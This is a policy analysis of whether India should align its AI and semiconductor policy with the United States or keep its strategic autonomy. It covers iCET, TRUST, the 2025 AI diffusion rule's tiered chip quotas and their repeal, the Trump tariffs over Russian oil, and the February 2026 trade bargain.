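# Should India align its AI and chip policy with the United States or keep its strategic autonomy?

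## Strategic autonomy and the first technology pact with Washington, 2023–2024

India depends on American chips, cloud services and AI models but wants to avoid binding itself to any great power. Since January 2023, when the Indian and US governments launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), policymakers in New Delhi have debated how far India can do both. A successor programme, TRUST, followed in February 2025, and a year later India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains.

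People who favour closer alignment argue that no other country can sell India comparable chips, and that Washington gives access to countries it trusts. People who favour autonomy reply that Washington could also withdraw that access, so India needs models and computing capacity that it can run without anyone's permission. The two sides disagree over how much India should promise in return for access, but hardly anyone on either side wants a treaty alliance or a complete break with the United States.

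### What Indian officials mean by autonomy

Strategic autonomy is India's policy of keeping its foreign and security decisions free from binding commitments to any great power. Multi-alignment is a way of pursuing that aim by working closely with several rival powers at once, issue by issue, but Indian politicians often use the two terms interchangeably. In *Address by Dr. Shashi Tharoor, Member of Parliament*, the opposition MP uses both to mean the freedom of action that successive governments have tried to preserve.

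The Ministry of External Affairs' *External Affairs Minister's speech at the 4th Ramnath Goenka Lecture* (2019) gives the fullest official account of India's strategic autonomy. In it, S. Jaishankar, who became foreign minister that year, dates the classic period of non-alignment to 1946–62, when India protected its choices by staying out of the camps led by the United States and the Soviet Union. That period ended when India lost a war with China. India then signed a defence agreement with Washington in 1964 and a treaty with Moscow in 1971, so even during the Cold War it relied on one side when it had to. After 1991, with only one superpower left, India's focus became strategic autonomy. It drew closer to the United States while protecting its option to build nuclear weapons and its position in trade talks.

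Multi-alignment is a policy for a world with more than two centres of power. India stayed out of blocs under non-alignment, but under multi-alignment it joins rival groupings at the same time, such as the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with China and Russia. In 2019 foreign minister S. Jaishankar found the term "more energetic, more participative" than the old policy of abstention but worried that it sounded opportunistic. By October 2025 his doubts had gone, and Firstpost quoted him as saying that multi-alignment "serves our interests well today".

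Jaishankar has also criticised how Indians use the older term. A brief from Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies, ISAS (2024), quotes his book *Why Bharat Matters*, in which he writes that Indians usually take strategic autonomy to mean "keeping distance from the West, especially the US", and that this has ironically produced "deep dependencies elsewhere". The brief identifies these as dependencies on Russian arms and Chinese manufactured goods. The passage supports the case for buying American, but if relying on Moscow for weapons reduces India's freedom, then relying on California for chips and computing does too.

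The government still uses the term. Jaishankar told the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that India was "very much wedded to strategic autonomy", according to S&P Global's *India says it is diversifying oil sources to bolster energy security* (2026). Business Today's *Tell me which country should we join* (2025) records his reply to the charge of fence-sitting: "you get off the fence and you land on somebody else's land". Neither statement provides a test for which promises to Washington would breach autonomy and which would merely exercise it.

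### Four commitments inside "alignment"

Aligning technology policy with the United States can mean joining a forum, buying US technology, excluding Chinese suppliers, or enforcing US export controls against third countries. India can do any of these without the others, and by the end of 2024 it had treated them very differently.

Joining a forum limits India's autonomy less than other forms of alignment with the United States. During Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state visit in June 2023, India signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for space exploration that 26 other countries had already signed, according to the White House's *Republic of India Official State Visit to the United States* (2023).

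Buying US technology goes further, because the buyer then needs spare parts and software updates for years. A large example is India's purchase of 31 MQ-9B drones from the American company General Atomics. The White House's *United States and India Continue to Expand Comprehensive and Global Strategic Partnership* (2024) lists the purchase as nearing conclusion. The deal still leaves India free to buy Russian or French aircraft.

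India began excluding Chinese suppliers before iCET existed. In May 2021, a year after a deadly border clash with China, its telecoms department approved 5G trials without equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Excluding Chinese suppliers can also bring Indian companies business. During the June 2023 visit, the two governments welcomed Indian companies' participation in Rip and Replace, the US programme that pays American carriers to remove Chinese network equipment.

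India has refused to commit to enforcing US controls against third countries. *Export Controls*, Konark Bhandari's memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the Global Export Controls Coalition, through which 39 countries deny Russia certain military items. India did not join. Membership would have given Washington influence over whom Indian companies may sell to, which would come much closer to violating strategic autonomy than a space accord or a drone contract.

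### How export controls work, and why Indians remember them

Export controls are government rules that forbid the transfer of listed technology to foreign countries or persons, or require a licence for it. An American company that wants to ship a computer abroad checks the Commerce Control List to see whether the machine needs a licence for that destination. It also checks the buyer against the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face stricter rules. If a licence is needed, officials decide the application under a published policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to outright denial. The rules also cover re-exports, so an Indian company passing an American chip on to a third country may need Washington's permission.

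India has been a target of this system. Its 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls, as Goswami recounts in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026). After India tested again in May 1998, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration published *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998). The rule set a policy of denying all Indian buyers goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons, with limited exceptions. It also added Indian nuclear, missile and military bodies to the Entity List.

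Under the 1998 rule, officials were to presume denial for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) going to a listed Indian organisation, and to judge other applications from India case by case. The rule was therefore narrower than a technology embargo, though it covered the state laboratories at the centre of India's strategic programmes.

The resentment has lasted. *India's responsible nuclear exceptionalism towards effective export controls*, from the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, calls the technology denials that followed India's 1974 nuclear test "nuclear apartheid". Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, is more hopeful and argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building what others refuse to sell.

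That lesson applies poorly to AI chips by Goswami's own criteria. Goswami finds that denial works when a few cooperating countries control the supply chain, the target cannot adapt easily and no alternative partner exists. Advanced chip fabrication meets these conditions fairly well because it is concentrated in a small number of plants. India's nuclear isolation also eased partly through negotiation, which led to the 2008 civil nuclear agreement with Washington. The history is stronger evidence that dependence is risky than that India could end its dependence through domestic manufacturing.

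India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, gaining a say in writing export-control lists that others had once used against it. Wassenaar, which dates from 1996, is the broadest of the four main export-control regimes. Its members agree on common lists of conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member issues its own licences. India keeps its own control list, known as SCOMET, in line with the common lists. In 2018 the US Commerce Department, citing India's place in the regimes, moved it into the top group for a licence exception that lets exporters ship many dual-use goods without individual licences.

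Membership did not oblige anyone to sell to India. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Goswami points out that any member, including Russia, can block an update to its control lists. That gives Washington a reason to create new controls outside Wassenaar.

### What iCET was and what it produced

Modi and President Joe Biden announced iCET in May 2022. It began work on 31 January 2023, when the two national security advisers, Ajit Doval and Jake Sullivan, led its first meeting in Washington. Running it from the security advisers' offices put export licensing, defence and science officials under one political lead. The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023) promises a standing mechanism to deal with regulatory barriers. The agenda covered AI, quantum technology, supercomputing, defence production, chips, space and telecoms. On chips, the two governments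 limited themselves to "mature technology nodes and packaging", meaning older manufacturing processes and the assembly of finished chips.

Doval and Sullivan met again in New Delhi on 17 June 2024. In the joint fact sheet, *India and the United States Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2024), the two governments pledged to prevent "leakage of sensitive and dual-use technologies to countries of concern". This was the closest they had come to a shared enforcement duty, but the text does not name the countries or set a procedure.

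The table separates what existed by late 2024 from what the governments had only announced. It includes projects from both the leaders' summits and iCET meetings.

| Project | Money | Position in late 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment of India's readiness for chip manufacturing | None stated | Finished | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| Seed funding for 10 US and Indian defence start-ups | Up to $1.2 million | Awarded | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
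| 11 joint research awards, including telecoms and machine learning | Over $5 million | Recipients selected | White House |
| 12 joint research awards, including chips | Nearly $10 million | Awarded | White House |
| Micron chip assembly and test plant, Gujarat | Up to $2.75 billion | Under construction | Micron, June 2023 |
| Global Challenges Institute for university research | Over $90 million across five years | Planned | White House |
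| Joint production of GE fighter-jet engines | None stated | In negotiation | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| National-security chip plant | None stated | Announced | White House |

The finished items, a study and roughly $16 million in grants, are small. Micron's plant at Sanand is a much larger project, but most of the money for it is Indian. When the American memory-chip maker announced the plant in June 2023, it said it would invest up to $825 million. India's central government was to cover half the project's cost and the state of Gujarat another fifth. The plant packages and tests memory chips from wafers that Micron makes elsewhere.

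In September 2024 Biden and Modi announced that two Indian companies, Bharat Semi and 3rdiTech, would work with the US Space Force on a national-security plant to make infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips, which are used in sensors, radios and power electronics. The Week's *India to get first national security semiconductor fabrication plant* (2024) cited people familiar with the plan, who said it was the US military's first such partnership with India and as significant as the civil nuclear deal. The two leaders gave no cost or opening date. Neither this plant nor Micron's would make the processors used to train and run AI models, so neither would reduce India's dependence on American suppliers for them.

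Washington made little progress on the promise most directly relevant to AI computing. In January 2023, the White House promised to work with Congress to lower barriers to exports of supercomputing technology and source code to India. The June 2024 fact sheet repeats the promise in nearly the same words, as work that "continues". Three months later, the two countries' leaders told their governments to "redouble efforts" on export controls.

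### Bhandari on the price of access

Konark Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India in New Delhi, has followed this problem more closely than most. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions on public policy, so his views are his own.

Bhandari (November 2023) warned in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* that Indians should not expect to benefit from US export controls the way countries such as Vietnam did from the US–China tariff war. Tariffs make Chinese goods more expensive, so buyers turn to other producers, whereas export controls cut off technology that buyers usually cannot replace. The US chip rules of October 2022 targeted China, but Japan and the Netherlands joined the effort with rules that name no target, so their officials can require a licence for exports to any country, including India.

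Bhandari also urged India to watch for intermediaries using the country to reach blocked buyers, amid concerns that Russian entities had already obtained microchips that way. The commentary was still fairly hopeful. The two governments had opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue that June to work through export-control disputes, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to ease computer sales to India.

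The Council on Foreign Relations memo is less optimistic. Bhandari wrote it after May 2025, when Washington rescinded the AI diffusion rule, which had sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. In Bhandari's account, India has benefited from conforming, since the United States gradually loosened controls on exports to it as India joined the export control regimes and signed technology partnerships. But India accepted those regimes because they single out no country. Washington now imposes more of its controls outside them, alone or with a few chosen partners, and for wider purposes, such as keeping its own technology a generation or two ahead of rivals. If India followed these controls too, it would lose markets in Russia and Iran. In return, its companies would avoid US sanctions, which Bhandari hesitates to call a benefit.

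According to the memo, less than $200 million of US exports to India move under a Commerce Department licence each year, and less than $250 million under a licence exception. Bhandari reasons that either most high-tech goods need no licence or, more likely, companies do not apply because they expect a refusal. The figures fit both explanations, but only the second would be evidence that controls are holding back trade. A survey of exporters would help settle which is right.

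India's own enforcement of export controls is also a source of friction. According to Indian customs data, exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia rose by 50,088 percent in the year to March 2024. Bhandari thinks India may be more a transit point for these tools than their original source, and proposes contracts that make companies liable for shipments to Russia. Rewriting SCOMET to match US law is "harder to imagine", because the Indian government believes the companies under US sanctions have not broken any domestic or multilateral rule.

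Bhandari's last observation counts against the hope that good conduct will earn India its chips. The Trump administration had just agreed to supply AI hardware to Gulf states, and it appeared to want investment in return.

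## India in the second tier of US chip controls, January to May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Indian buyers had not faced such limits before, because the US chip controls of 2022 and 2023 applied to China and other countries of concern. The new rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world but exempted 18 close partners, which did not include India.

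Washington wrote the rule alone, outside the export-control regimes that India had spent years joining. The Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The rule still matters to the argument over alignment because its cap on chip exports to India gave a numerical measure of how far Washington trusted the country.

### Three tiers and four ways to buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups, which commentators call tiers. Companies from Tier 1 (the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) could buy chips for use in Tier 1 countries without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and officials were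 to deny licences for them by default. India was in Tier 2 with all the remaining countries, including Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

To qualify for Tier 1, a country needed measures against the diversion of technology and an industry likely to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes India's placement in Tier 2, despite its close strategic and trade ties with the United States, to its "legacy of nonalignment".

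Chips could reach India in four ways:

- **Small orders.** Each buyer could import a fixed amount of computing power a year without a licence, provided that it certified it was within the limit.
- **Ordinary licences.** Officials would presume approval until India as a whole reached its limit for 2025–27, and would then refuse. The limit could double if the Indian government gave Washington security assurances.
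- **Approved Indian operators.** A data-centre company could apply to become a "national validated end user", with its own allowance that rose each quarter.
- **Approved foreign operators.** Companies from Tier 1 countries, such as the big American cloud providers, could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, including India.

The rule counts computing power rather than the number of chips. Its unit, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. *Computational Resource Control* (Pradhan 2025), a brief for India's defence institute MP-IDSA, gives the usual calculation for Nvidia's H100. The chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The same method gives 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200, which performs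 2,250 trillion operations per second.

Dividing the rule's limits by those two figures gives the following approximate allowances.

| Allowance | TPP in the rule | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Ordinary licences, all India, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
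| One approved Indian operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One approved Indian operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| One approved Indian operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The H100 column matches the figures that Sahu and Rao (2025) published for the Takshashila Institution. The rules did not cap India at 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip), which is the question in their paper's title. That figure, which dominated Indian coverage, applied only to buyers without their own approval, and several Indian operators could each have held the larger allowance. Sahu and Rao's list of routes omits an important one, approved American companies.

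Pradhan questions the calculation that put India's limit at 50,000 H100s. Nvidia also advertises a speed for the H100 that is twice the one used in that calculation, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data. If officials had counted that speed, the limit would have been about 25,000 H100s. A later American rule suggests that they do not count it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, with more memory, and its TPP would be over 31,000 by Pradhan's alternative method.

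### What the limits would have meant in practice

In early 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for shared computing, planned to deploy 10,000 to 18,000 chips. The ordinary licence limit would easily have covered this many H100s. Even if the Mission had bought 18,000 B200s, India could have imported another 4,000 under the limit.

The 22,000 B200s that India could import under ordinary licences would use about 4 percent of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. Nvidia's racks for that generation hold 72 chips and draw up to 130 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 22,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Cooling would add a little more. An approved Indian operator using its full 2027 allowance would reach about 250 megawatts. Reliance Industries, the conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, was planning a three-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, to run on Nvidia's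 newest chips.

The limits did not restrict Indian demand at its January 2025 level, but they would have blocked the largest Indian plans. They would also have allowed fewer chips each time Nvidia released a faster one. At a meeting in Delhi that April, reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an executive from an American chip company predicted that India would soon exceed its cap, partly because buyers wanted next-generation chips, of which the cap would allow about 17,000.

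Import figures from a year later support the executive's view. Sunil Gupta, who heads the Indian data-centre company Yotta, told Business Today (2026) that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year. At that rate, India would import at least 60,000 in three years, which is above the ordinary limit even if every chip were an H100. Some of those chips would have gone to approved operators and not counted toward it, so India might not have hit the limit, but the figures suggest that the spare room would have lasted only a year or two.

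### Why American cloud companies had an advantage

An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place up to a quarter outside Tier 1 and up to 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips the company placed abroad would not count against the host country's limit.

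A cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide could install 70,000 of them in India, and this allowance would grow in proportion to its worldwide total. All unapproved Indian buyers together could import fewer than 70,000 by ordinary licence over three years.

On paper, an approved Indian operator had a higher limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. An American company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide to match the 2027 limit. To get approved, the Indian operator had to meet FedRAMP High, a security standard that American cloud companies already follow for government work, and reduce its reliance on Chinese suppliers. Sahu and Rao thought approval was implausible unless the two governments first reached an agreement, in which Washington would probably seek assurances on foreign policy as well as cybersecurity.

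India had declined this form of alignment when it stayed out of the coalition restricting exports to Russia. The rule did not mention that coalition, but Sahu and Rao expected that Washington might tighten the limits if Indian companies passed chips on to Russia.

Delays in approval would have added to the American advantage. Data-centre builders borrow heavily and start repaying whether or not they have chips to install. CSIS reasoned that operators waiting for approval would lease their buildings to American cloud companies rather than leave them empty.

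### The security case

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule by telling reporters that the US led in AI development and chip design, and that it was "critical that we keep it that way" (Fortune, 2025).

The bureau argued that a control aimed only at China would not prevent smuggling, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. It also expected the next generation of AI models to make weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks easier to develop. Training such models takes thousands of chips in one place, which makes large clusters easier to regulate than software. The bureau therefore set the allowance for approved Tier 2 operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

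By this reasoning, the bureau intended the rule's effect on Jamnagar. It wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to build any model short of the frontier, and only a project of Jamnagar's size would have let an Indian company go beyond that limit. The case for placing India in Tier 2 is weaker. A general risk of diversion justifies inspections and reporting, which the rule already required, but it does not show that chips are more likely to be diverted from a large data centre in Gujarat than from one in Spain.

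### Reactions in India and from American companies

The Indian government said little in public. Officials told reporters that the commerce and electronics ministries were studying the effect of the US curbs on India's AI programme, according to the Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025).

Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian computer company HCL, told Digital Terminal that the rule brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again". KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India’s AI & Tech Growth* (2025) reports that Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected the rule to affect mainly data centres needing hundreds of thousands of GPUs. He told CIO Insider that small facilities could carry on, and that India's chip-design centres might help it win licences. The worked example supports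 his distinction between large and small facilities.

India's planned 10,000-GPU supercomputer fits within the limit even on Pradhan's lower count, although Pradhan saw substantial challenges for the plan. The same brief acknowledges that most Tier 2 countries needed less than they were allowed. A Business Standard column took the opposite view from Pradhan, arguing that Indian companies could still rent computers abroad and could each import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At the column's price of $25,000 per chip, that is about $42 million of hardware per company each year, which is ample for a start-up but very little for a company as large as Reliance.

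The AI diffusion rule restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and placed no new limits on using American models over the internet. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* was therefore wrong to warn that Indian start-ups could lose access to Llama and to OpenAI.

The same article quotes two American executives. Ned Finkle, a vice-president at Nvidia, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that it would push countries towards Chinese technology, and named India among the friends it had wrongly put in the second tier. The two companies had different sales at stake. Nvidia would have lost customers, while Microsoft could have expected its own authorisation and perhaps some cloud customers who could no longer get chips themselves.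 Smith's objection is more persuasive because it was partly against his company's interest, although the 7 percent ceiling would have constrained Microsoft too.

Raj Shekhar, a fellow at ORF America, the Observer Research Foundation's US affiliate, thought the January rule did the most damage to trust. He also works on responsible AI at nasscom, India's software industry association, but wrote as an ORF America fellow. He accepted the earlier controls on China and would have accepted controls on intermediaries if Washington had evidence against them. But he called the new rule an excess of fear, given that India belonged to the Quad and had built a strategic partnership with Washington. He suggested that Washington trade chip access for cooperation on AI safety, shared data or lower tariffs. A defender of strategic autonomy might object to those terms even more than to a quota.

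### Investment, talent and drift

The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* finds that India could have obtained all the chips it wanted for the next few years even under the framework. It still welcomes the repeal. Multinationals run many of their engineering centres in India, and the framework might have led them to put their most advanced work in a Tier 1 country to avoid the risk of being refused chips. Investment and skilled people would have followed that work out of India.

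Sahu and Rao add that the approval route would have deepened dependence, because an Indian operator that rebuilt its data centres to American standards would find it costly to switch to Chinese hardware and software later. They still advise the government to seek approvals for strategic projects in the short term and to explore open chip designs in the long term.

The investment argument is plausible, but no one could test it, since Washington dropped the rule before companies had to comply. It depends more on the existence of a quota than on its size, because a company deciding where to put a ten-year project would worry about limits after 2027, which the bureau had not set.

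CSIS ranked India second to Malaysia among the countries that the rule would hurt, though India's reliance on American cloud companies would limit the harm. It warned that Tier 2 governments would comply in public and then reduce their exposure to Washington, as Western governments had tried to "de-risk" from China. They might develop modest chips of their own and build on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

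CSIS's figures suggest that any drift toward Chinese hardware would be slow. Huawei's Ascend 910B ran at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and China would need most of its chip output at home. Drift toward Chinese models was more likely, because anyone can download them. CSIS also wrongly predicted that Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it, which shows how poorly even specialists could predict American policy a few months ahead.

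### TRUST and its promise on AI infrastructure

Before companies had to comply with the rule, Washington promised India more computing power. Trump and Modi announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) in a joint statement on 13 February 2025. TRUST covered most of the same fields as iCET and kept its basic bargain that the two governments would lower regulatory barriers and protect sensitive technology.

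The main addition was a plan for the governments to work with companies, by the end of 2025, on a road map for large-scale AI infrastructure "of US origin" in India. The road map would identify obstacles to financing, building and powering that infrastructure. The governments also promised to cooperate on access to processors.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the predominant view in India was that the diffusion rule would make it harder for American companies to build AI infrastructure and develop models there, both central aims of TRUST.

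The repeal three months later removed that obstacle for every Tier 2 country, so it is weak evidence that TRUST itself had benefited India. In February 2026 Gupta still listed "faster and easier access to high-end chips" among India's needs. He estimated that providing AI to the whole population would take millions of GPUs and six to nine gigawatts of data centres within five to seven years.

### The repeal and the rules since

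The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Industry and Tier 2 governments had been making these complaints for months. The timing also suited President Trump's tour of the Gulf that week. The deals he announced there included the sale of 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia (Pradhan 2025, *From Diffusion to Discretion*).

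In practice the quotas no longer applied to Indian buyers, but the bureau had not finished repealing the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the bureau said it would not enforce the rule while it completed the repeal and wrote a replacement. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, noted that the bureau had given no timetable for the replacement and no indication of its contents. Eight months later, when the bureau changed its policy on chip sales to China, it was still amending a paragraph that came from the diffusion rule.

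Other controls stayed in place, and the bureau issued three guidance documents on the day of the repeal. The first warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. An Indian data centre that turned to Huawei to avoid dependence on Nvidia would therefore risk US penalties. The second said that supplying chips or cloud computing to train AI models may need a licence when the supplier knows the work will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another embargoed country. The third listed warning signs of smuggling, such as a sudden jump in orders. Members of Congress proposed a Chip Security Act, which would make exported chips report their location. The Takshashila Institution objected that this would compromise the autonomy of even friendly countries.

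Washington has since moved from rationing its technology to promoting it. A July 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) created the American AI Exports Program to sell chips, models and software abroad together as "full-stack" packages. The Commerce Department took proposals from April to June 2026. A buyer gets computing power quickly but depends on American suppliers at every layer.

US policy towards China also loosened. The January 2026 rule let officials review sales of chips up to the level of the H200 to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming denial. A year earlier, Washington had planned to limit how many chips of that class India could buy.

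After the repeal, Takshashila suggested that the Indian government reconsider buying GPUs for a national computing pool, since companies could now import what they needed. That would save public money as long as access lasts. But the United States had just imposed a quota and dropped it within four months, and India had little say in either decision.

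## From 50 percent tariffs to a US-led coalition, mid-2025 to spring 2026

Less than three months after the United States stopped limiting chip sales to India, it raised its tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Trump was using India's dependence on the American market to change its foreign policy. Although the tariffs did not restrict what American companies could sell to India, Indians could easily imagine him using their dependence on American chips or software in the same way. The two governments settled the oil dispute in February 2026, and two weeks later India joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition.

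### How the rate reached 50 percent

Indian goods had faced an extra 10 percent duty since 5 April 2025, under Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries. A further 15 percent, specific to India, followed on 7 August, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India and Announces Framework for Bilateral* (2026). On 6 August, Trump signed another order adding 25 percent from 27 August. That brought the total to 50 percent, with exceptions for some goods, according to EY's *US imposes additional tariffs on India for buying oil from Russia* (2025).

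The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) ties the last 25 percentage points of the tariff to oil. Trump argued that India bought huge quantities of Russian oil, resold much of it at a profit and so helped Moscow pay for its war in Ukraine. Officials were to look into other buyers, but the order penalised only India. The Indian foreign ministry called it "unfair, unjustified and unreasonable".

During the iCET years, India had stayed out of the coalition restricting exports to Russia and suffered no obvious loss. The August order penalized that kind of independence with tariffs.

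### Calls for Indian software

In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2025, nine days after Trump signed the oil order, Modi urged Indians to build their own operating systems, cybersecurity tools and AI. In September the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he was moving his documents and spreadsheets to Zoho, an Indian rival to Microsoft's and Google's office software.

Microsoft had also contributed to this mood in July, when it cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. The episode supports the case for digital independence better than the tariffs do, because an American company withdrew software that an Indian company was using.

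India has a domestic substitute for foreign spreadsheet software in Zoho, but none yet for foreign AI processors. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) finds that Indians have made progress on their own models and applications, but that the main constraint is still computing power, which comes from Nvidia's and Google's chips.

### Hedges in Beijing, Moscow and Brussels

At the end of August 2025, days after the 50 percent rate took effect, Modi flew to Tianjin for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It was his first trip to China in seven years, and he met Xi Jinping there. The tariffs sped up a repair of relations that India and China had begun in 2024.

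Better relations with Beijing could secure electronic parts and machinery for Indian factories, but not many AI chips. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips and chipmaking equipment, and Bhandari observes that they are giving up markets such as India to meet demand at home. China is also a risky supplier of materials. Rami Niranjan Desai of the India Foundation, a Delhi think tank, recalls in ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026) that Beijing answered Trump's tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which advanced electronics require. Indian developers could download Chinese open-weight models regardless of relations between the two governments.

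Russian president Vladimir Putin visited New Delhi in December 2025. Russia can sell India oil and weapons, but it is cut off from advanced chips and has no substitute to offer.

India's largest economic hedge was a trade agreement with the European Union, which the two sides finished negotiating in January 2026. According to Business Standard's *US trade pact to be operationalised once India gets competitive edge* (2026), trade minister Piyush Goyal expected to sign the EU agreement in December and bring it into force in February or March 2027. The agreement would give Indian exporters an alternative to the US market, but it would help much less with computing. The Netherlands supplies the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, but only countries with advanced chip plants can use them, and the Dutch government has its own controls on exporting them. No European company sells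 a close substitute for Nvidia's processors.

### Could Washington rely on India?

Americans were also debating India. Shortly before the August 2025 tariffs, *Foreign Affairs* published *India's Great-Power Delusions*, a critique by Ashley Tellis, a strategist at the Carnegie Endowment who had worked on the 2008 civil nuclear agreement. He argued that India wants a world of several great powers, which would constrain the United States as well as China. In his view, India is too weak to balance China alone, and by refusing an alliance it discourages the one country that could help. His argument implies that Washington should expect little Indian support in a crisis in return for sharing chip technology.

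The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, wants closer ties for commercial and scientific reasons. In its *U.S.-India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), the United States contributes AI models and trusted computing power, while India contributes engineers, data, a growing market and experience of running digital systems for a whole population. Those reasons would hold even if Tellis were right about how India would behave in a war. But SCSP's *The U.S.–India AI Moment* also advises India to "complement America's AI infrastructure stack instead of replicating it", which is what advocates of autonomy fear.

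The Indian scholar C. Raja Mohan offers a useful counterpoint to Tellis, though he was not responding to him. *India and the United States* (Mohan 2026) argues that the two countries increasingly depend on each other. India has no other partner with comparable computing power, research and private-sector innovation, and the United States needs India's workforce, data and market. Technology cooperation therefore continued despite the tariffs and Indian anger at Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025.

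Mohan cites Google's plan to invest $15 billion in a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Google announced the plan in October 2025, while the 50 percent tariff was in force, so the example supports the claim that business ties held up. It is weaker evidence about the US government, which can still restrict what Google provides in India.

### The bargain of February 2026

Trump removed the oil tariff on 7 February 2026. According to his order, *Modifying Duties To Address Threats to the United States* (Federal Register, 2026), India had "committed to stop directly or indirectly importing Russian Federation oil", had said it would buy American energy and had agreed to a ten-year framework for defence cooperation. Trump judged that India had taken steps to "align sufficiently" with Washington on security, diplomacy and economic policy. The Commerce Secretary was to monitor India's imports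 of Russian oil, and if they resumed, officials would advise Trump on whether to bring the tariff back.

The *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two governments' account of the trade deal published by India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, does not mention Russia. The oil commitment therefore rests on Trump's word, and Jaishankar could still tell an audience in Munich that month that India was wedded to strategic autonomy. If India did make the promise, it is hard to reconcile with that policy, because a foreign government had judged India's foreign policy and arranged to keep checking it.

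The joint statement set out a framework for an interim agreement. India would cut or remove tariffs on all American industrial goods and many farm products, and the United States would lower its reciprocal tariff rate from 25 to 18 percent. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, technology and coking coal over five years.

In the framework, the governments promised to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs, and to cooperate on export controls and investment screening. India would end import licensing that delayed or capped purchases of American computing and telecoms equipment. Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) reported that the GPU promise reassured industry observers but did not immediately change export rules. The chip quotas were already gone, so India needed protection against new ones,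 which the framework did not provide.

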